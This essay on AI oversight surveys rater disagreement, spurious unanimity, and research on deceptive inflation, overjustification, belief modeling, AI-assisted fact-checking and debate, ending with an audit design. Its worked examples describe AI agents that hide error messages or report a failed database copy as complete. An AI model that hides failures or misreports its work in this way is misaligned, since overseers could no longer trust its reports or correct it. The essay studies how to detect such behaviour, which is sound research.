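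*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes training reward models to represent potential jurors, filtering them through a democratic process, and letting the jury change over time. The work is still a proof of concept.

A developer could instead give the decision to an accountable body, such as a safety board that publishes its reasons and hears appeals. Such a body can consider harm to outsiders and change its mind when someone shows that its reasoning was wrong. But it is slow, and its authority depends on who appoints it, so it would do better to settle the rules and a few difficult cases than to label thousands of items.

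The case for a single standard is strong when the rules concern safety. Users and auditors need to know what a system will refuse, and a person who wants dangerous instructions shouldn't be able to choose the most lenient interpretation. Randomizing between interpretations is worse. If a system followed a lenient reading 40% of the time, someone who asked five times would have a 92% chance of getting the instructions at least once.

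The case for using several standards is that people experience harm differently. Whether a word is an insult depends on who says it and where. A single rule may impose the habits of the people who wrote it on everyone else. A strict rule can also hurt people, for example by blocking frank health advice that some users need.

Each of these arguments is strongest for a different kind of question. When a reply could injure people who never agreed to the risk, the system should follow one rule. When the effects fall mainly on the user, as with tone or how many warnings to include, it can adapt. Even with a single rule, the developer should keep each rater's label. If members of one group keep objecting to replies that the rule allows, the developer has reason to review the rule, but a majority label would hide those objections.

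### When raters agree for opposite reasons

All these methods start from disagreement, but agreement can be misleading too. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls it *spurious unanimity* when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a small, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbor. Some expect the bridge to end the old way of life, which they would welcome, while the others love the old way of life and expect it to survive. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge.

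Something similar can happen when two raters judge a reply that explains how to open a locked door. Farah thinks the method works and wants people to have it. Greg thinks that a working method would help burglars, but that this one is useless. He would rather the system gave a harmless dud than a refusal, because the user will stop asking. If a refusal is worth 0 to both of them, their invented judgments might be:

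| | Chance that the method works | Value if it works | Value if it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 0.9 | +10 | −5 | +8.5 |
| Greg | 0.1 | −10 | +2 | +0.8 |

Both pass the reply, but they agree only because neither knows whether the method works. If they learned that it does, Greg would fail the reply, and if they learned that it doesn't, Farah would. Averaging their beliefs and values separately changes the verdict from pass to fail. The average chance that the method works is 0.5, and the average values are 0 if it works and −1.5 if it doesn't, so the expected value is −0.75. Averaging the values assumes that their scales are comparable, which would be hard to establish.

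The shared label may do little harm on this one reply. But it trains a reward model as if both raters approved of such instructions, and the model may then give a high score to a reply whose method plainly works.

A panel could detect spurious agreement by asking each rater three questions: how likely the method is to work, whether the reply should pass if it does, and whether it should pass if it doesn't. Farah and Greg would give opposite answers to all three. The panel could also show everyone the result of trying the method and have them rate the reply again. If they no longer agree, their original agreement was probably spurious. Developers usually send only disputed items for a second look, so they would have to include some unanimous ones.

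Mongin gives another example, in which people agree for the same reason but are wrong. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, then put it back. Neither sees the other's ball. An observer asks whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who has drawn a white ball will assume that the other person drew a black one, and answer "odd". If both say "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is two and their answer must be wrong. The two people would see this too if someone asked them what they had drawn.

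## When all overseers lack the same evidence

If no member of a panel has seen the decisive evidence, the panel can't correct itself by sharing what its members know, as the two people with the urn could. This matters most for *overseers*, the raters who decide whether to accept, correct or stop an AI system's work, because they often judge a long task from a short report.

Suppose an AI agent has to copy 10,000 customer records to a new database. It reports that the job is complete, and five overseers read the report. The agent's log contains 300 error messages, one for each record that failed to copy, but the rating page doesn't display the log. All five overseers start with log odds of 0 that the job went well and add 2.2 for the clear report, which gives a probability of 0.90, so they accept the work. If they had seen the log, each would have subtracted 5 from the log odds and ended at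 a probability of 0.06.

The overseers' ratings have zero variance, so there is no disagreement to split into differences in evidence and differences in interpretation. The two-round study wouldn't help, because its shared file contains only what the overseers already knew or found. Sharpening would only make the panel more confident in the wrong verdict.

Disagreement among the overseers wouldn't necessarily expose the problem either. If they argued about whether the report was too brief, researchers could correctly trace the whole argument to different criteria, and all five overseers would still be wrong about the records.

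### Judging what seems to have happened

The usual way of training a reward model assumes that overseers saw everything the AI system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when they didn't. In their model, an overseer sees something such as a log and forms a belief about which of several histories produced it. The overseer then judges the average value of those histories:

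apparent value of a log = sum over histories of (belief that it happened × its value).

When the overseer compares two logs, the Bradley–Terry formula applies to these apparent values instead of the actual ones. If each history always produces the same log, a reward model trained on the comparisons learns how good the work looks, and reinforcement learning then favors the work that looks best.

Lang and colleagues define two faults that can result, both by comparison with another system. A system shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better and overseers overestimate its work more. It shows *overjustification* if overseers underestimate its work less but the work is worse. Neither definition depends on the system's intent. In their example of overjustification, a PhD student spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail. The advisor is better informed, but there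 is no time left to plan what to do next.

They proved that if the system that looks best isn't really the best, and the best system doesn't look best, then the one that looks best must show at least one of these two faults when compared with the best.

### A failure that leaves no message

One example concerns an agent that installs software. It has already installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can either stop or try to install a second program. Success brings the total to 11 points and failure brings it to −4. The agent can also try to install the program with error messages switched off. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the user would rather know about it.

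If only the driver appears in the log, the overseer can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. An overseer who thinks the two are equally likely gives the log an apparent value of (1 − 5) / 2 = −2, which is still better than the −4 for a visible failure.

The table compares the agent's options in two situations. In the first, the installation works 50% of the time, and the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a missing message means a hidden failure. In the second, the installation works 10% of the time, and the overseer thinks that chance is 90%.

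| What the agent does | Actual value, first case | Apparent value, first case | Actual value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs with normal messages | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, hiding errors looks best to the overseer even though a normal installation is best, so training produces deceptive inflation. The normal installation would look better only if the overseer's suspicion exceeded 5/6, or about 83%.

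In the second case, the overseer is that suspicious, which leads to a different problem called overjustification. The agent should stop, but stopping looks like a hidden failure. Training therefore favors attempting an installation that will probably fail, because its error message proves that the agent hid nothing.

Making the overseer less suspicious wouldn't fix the second case. If a hidden attempt fails, it leaves the same log as stopping, and if it works, the log shows a success message, so on average it looks better than stopping however suspicious the overseer is. Telling overseers to be more trusting or more careful therefore isn't a general remedy for a missing log.

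### When feedback still reveals the true values

If overseers see everything and choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, enough comparisons determine the value of every history, apart from a constant added to all of them. The constant doesn't affect which behavior is best.

If overseers see only part of what happened, a developer could try to correct for it. If the developer knows exactly what the overseers believe when they see each log, the developer can search for values that would explain the feedback, given those beliefs.

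Sometimes many sets of values fit the feedback equally well. In the software example, a successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the agent switched off the error messages. Suppose the overseer thinks these two cases are equally likely, and each is worth 11 points. The feedback would be the same if a success with error messages on were worth 1 point and a success with them off were worth 21, because the average would still be 11. More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish between these two sets of values. A reward model that learned the second set would encourage the agent to hide errors, even if the developer had described the overseer's beliefs perfectly.

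Lang and colleagues call what feedback leaves undetermined the *ambiguity*. It is the set of all changes to the values that could come from changing the rewards for individual steps and that average to zero for each log under the overseer's beliefs. Feedback determines the true values, up to the constant, exactly when the only such change is zero.

That condition holds in another of their examples, where an agent installs Python and can then add NumPy, a package for numerical work. A quiet success leaves no message, so it looks the same as stopping after Python. Ordinary training wrongly favors skipping NumPy if the overseer is trusting, or producing a long, unwanted log that proves the installation worked if the overseer is suspicious. But values in the model are sums of rewards for each step, so the value of stopping can be calculated from the outcomes with distinctive logs. The value of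 a quiet success can then be calculated from the average for the unclear log.

Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of these two examples with an artificial overseer. Ordinary training never produced the best behavior. Training that accounted for the overseer's beliefs produced it three times, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

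The model describes a single overseer with fixed values. It applies equally to a panel whose members all see the same log and read it the same way, so adding members to such a panel doesn't help.

### Modeling what overseers believe

Real overseers don't assign probabilities to every possible history of a task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether code is simple or has a security flaw:

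feedback = sum over features of (how strongly the overseer believes it is present × how much the overseer values it).

An early experiment illustrates the idea. A simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball, and people watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from that angle it seemed to be holding it. Taken at face value, their feedback rewards putting the hand in front of the ball, but a developer who knows what they believed can treat the approval as a reward for grasping.

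This works only if the developer is right about the overseers' beliefs. In a hypothetical example, an overseer gives 3 points to sound code and 3 points to code with a security flaw that the overseer missed. The overseer notices the same flaw in a third piece and gives it −5. This overseer therefore deducts 8 points for the flaw. A developer who wrongly assumes that the overseer noticed the flaw both times would infer a deduction of 0 points in one case and 8 in the other, and might settle on 4.

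A developer could just as well make the opposite mistake, assuming the overseer missed the first flaw when the overseer had seen it and considered it harmless. The developer would then discard evidence about the overseer's values. Chloe was in this position when she checked the citation and didn't much mind, whereas Ben never checked it.

Lang and Forré also show that feedback alone can't reveal how overseers value a feature they never notice. In one of their examples, an overseer judges four pieces of code and misses the security flaw in one of them. A reward function that *rewards* security flaws fits this feedback as well as the true one does. Adding one piece of code in which the overseer does notice a security flaw removes the ambiguity. So unless the developer already knows something about the overseers' values, the overseers have to catch each kind of fault at least sometimes, though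 not every time.

For practical use, they suggest building the belief model from a large AI model. The developer could ask it to think about the material as a typical human evaluator would, or use an earlier, less capable version that might miss the same things people do. They call this part of their proposal speculative and have not tested it. A model that answers like a person may still internally represent facts that the person missed.

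### Does AI assistance supply the missing evidence?

A developer could have another AI system help overseers find what they missed, instead of modeling it. This help may give overseers new evidence or only change how they weigh the evidence they have. An experiment on fact-checking separated these two effects fairly well.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Separate groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. On 280 sentences the fact-checker was unsure about, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time, while those who saw its search results and word-for-word quotes from websites were right 73.3% of the time. The quotes raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker had reached the right verdict, and did no measurable harm when it had reached the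 wrong one.

Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict brought accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right. But people did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The reasoning and verdict were mostly an opinion about evidence people could already read, so they probably changed how people weighed it. A group that saw two opposing write-ups, as in a one-round debate, did no better than people working alone.

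This kind of help can also affect agreement. In a follow-up, individuals who saw the quotes were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. If five such people made independent errors, the majority would be right about 90% of the time, so they seem to have shared some errors. After the pool of raters had gained practice, the quotes no longer helped, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence scores reduced accuracy.

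In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on questions the model was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The explanations may have given people new facts, but people had no independent evidence to help them catch the model's mistakes.

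Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones, which helped with questions about long texts but not with detecting deception. They suspect that the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI was deceiving anyone. Overseers can carefully examine everything they are given and still lack the evidence they need.

### What debate adds

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare this with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

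*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate and a single AI adviser on claims about COVID-19. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The AI systems gave judges evidence from cited reference sources in both setups, but judges got the case for each side only in a debate.

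Half of the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were skeptical. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, so the gap between them stayed at about 2 points. With a single adviser, the skeptical judges improved by 5 points and the mainstream ones got worse by more than 7. Two groups can have similar accuracy and still give different answers, so these figures are weak evidence of whether debate made individual judges agree.

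*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, without giving the debaters special sources. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Guessing would give 50%, so the debates did more to correct mistaken beliefs than to make the judges reliable. The debaters may have supplied facts from their training, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the judges learned new facts or just weighed the same evidence differently.

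When groups of judges discussed the question after the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62%. They had all read the same debate, so they may have had little left to tell one another.

Forcing AI judges to agree made them less accurate. Carro and colleagues put three copies of one model on a panel, instructed them to start from different beliefs and required a consensus. Group accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. The judges reached full agreement without gaining any new evidence about the question. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and didn't have to agree, perhaps partly because different models have different information.

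Earlier studies, as Carro and colleagues summarize them, also suggest that access to evidence matters. Debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat judges answering alone. In the database example, debaters would need the log to quote the error messages. If they had only the agent's report, they would be as badly informed as the panel.

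### Auditing with the full record

A developer can look for missing evidence directly by giving some overseers everything the system recorded. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive ratings based on full observation with many cheap ones based on partial observation. Nobody seems to have tested this as a way to find what a rating panel can't see, but a simple test would be easy to run.

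The developer picks a random sample of finished tasks and randomly assigns overseers to two panels. One panel sees the ordinary rating page. The other also gets the full record, including commands, error messages and changed files, along with enough time to search it. The developer's own software should collect this record, because an agent's summary of its work may leave out the same things as its report. Everyone uses the same instructions. With 200 tasks, the majority verdicts might look like this:

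| | Full record: accept | Full record: reject |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page: accept | 156 | 28 |
| Ordinary page: reject | 4 | 12 |

The ordinary panel accepts 92% of the tasks and the other panel accepts 80%, a difference of 12 points with a margin of error of about 5 points. The ordinary panel probably overestimated the 28 tasks in the top right and underestimated the 4 in the bottom left.

A second ordinary panel rating the same tasks would serve as a control. If the two ordinary panels disagreed on 10 tasks, 5 in each direction, noise would explain only a small part of the 28.

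The developer should compare the two panels' verdicts, not just how much the members of each panel disagree with each other. Both panels could be unanimous on every task and still give opposite verdicts on 32 of them. The panel with the full record might even disagree more, because once overseers know that 300 records are missing, some may reject the job while others accept it with a correction. They would be disagreeing about how much the errors matter, which they couldn't do before anyone had seen the errors.

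After rating each task, overseers should also say what they think the agent did. Their answers give the developer data for a belief model. In the software example, the answers would show how often overseers suspect a hidden failure, while the full records would show how often one occurred. The question should come after the rating because asking it first might prompt overseers to look for problems they would otherwise have missed. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), an experiment with 369 participants, likewise asked its questions about bias only after the verdict.

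If the audit finds that a certain kind of message changes verdicts, it is usually best to include messages of that kind on the ordinary rating page. Asking overseers to be more suspicious leaves them guessing about evidence they can't see and may encourage overjustification. The developer should also check past ratings of similar tasks before using them for training.

A small audit can miss rare failures. If 200 random tasks contain no hidden failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Where a failure would be very harmful, the developer should audit a larger share of the tasks. If software extracts the important parts of a long record, a few overseers should work from the raw version, because the software can leave out evidence.

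Even a complete record helps only people who can understand it. Lang and Forré point out that an overseer may read every line of a mathematical proof and still not know whether it is correct. Both panels could then accept the same faulty proof, and the audit would show no difference between them. To catch this, the developer needs some tasks with known answers, such as proofs that a computer can check.
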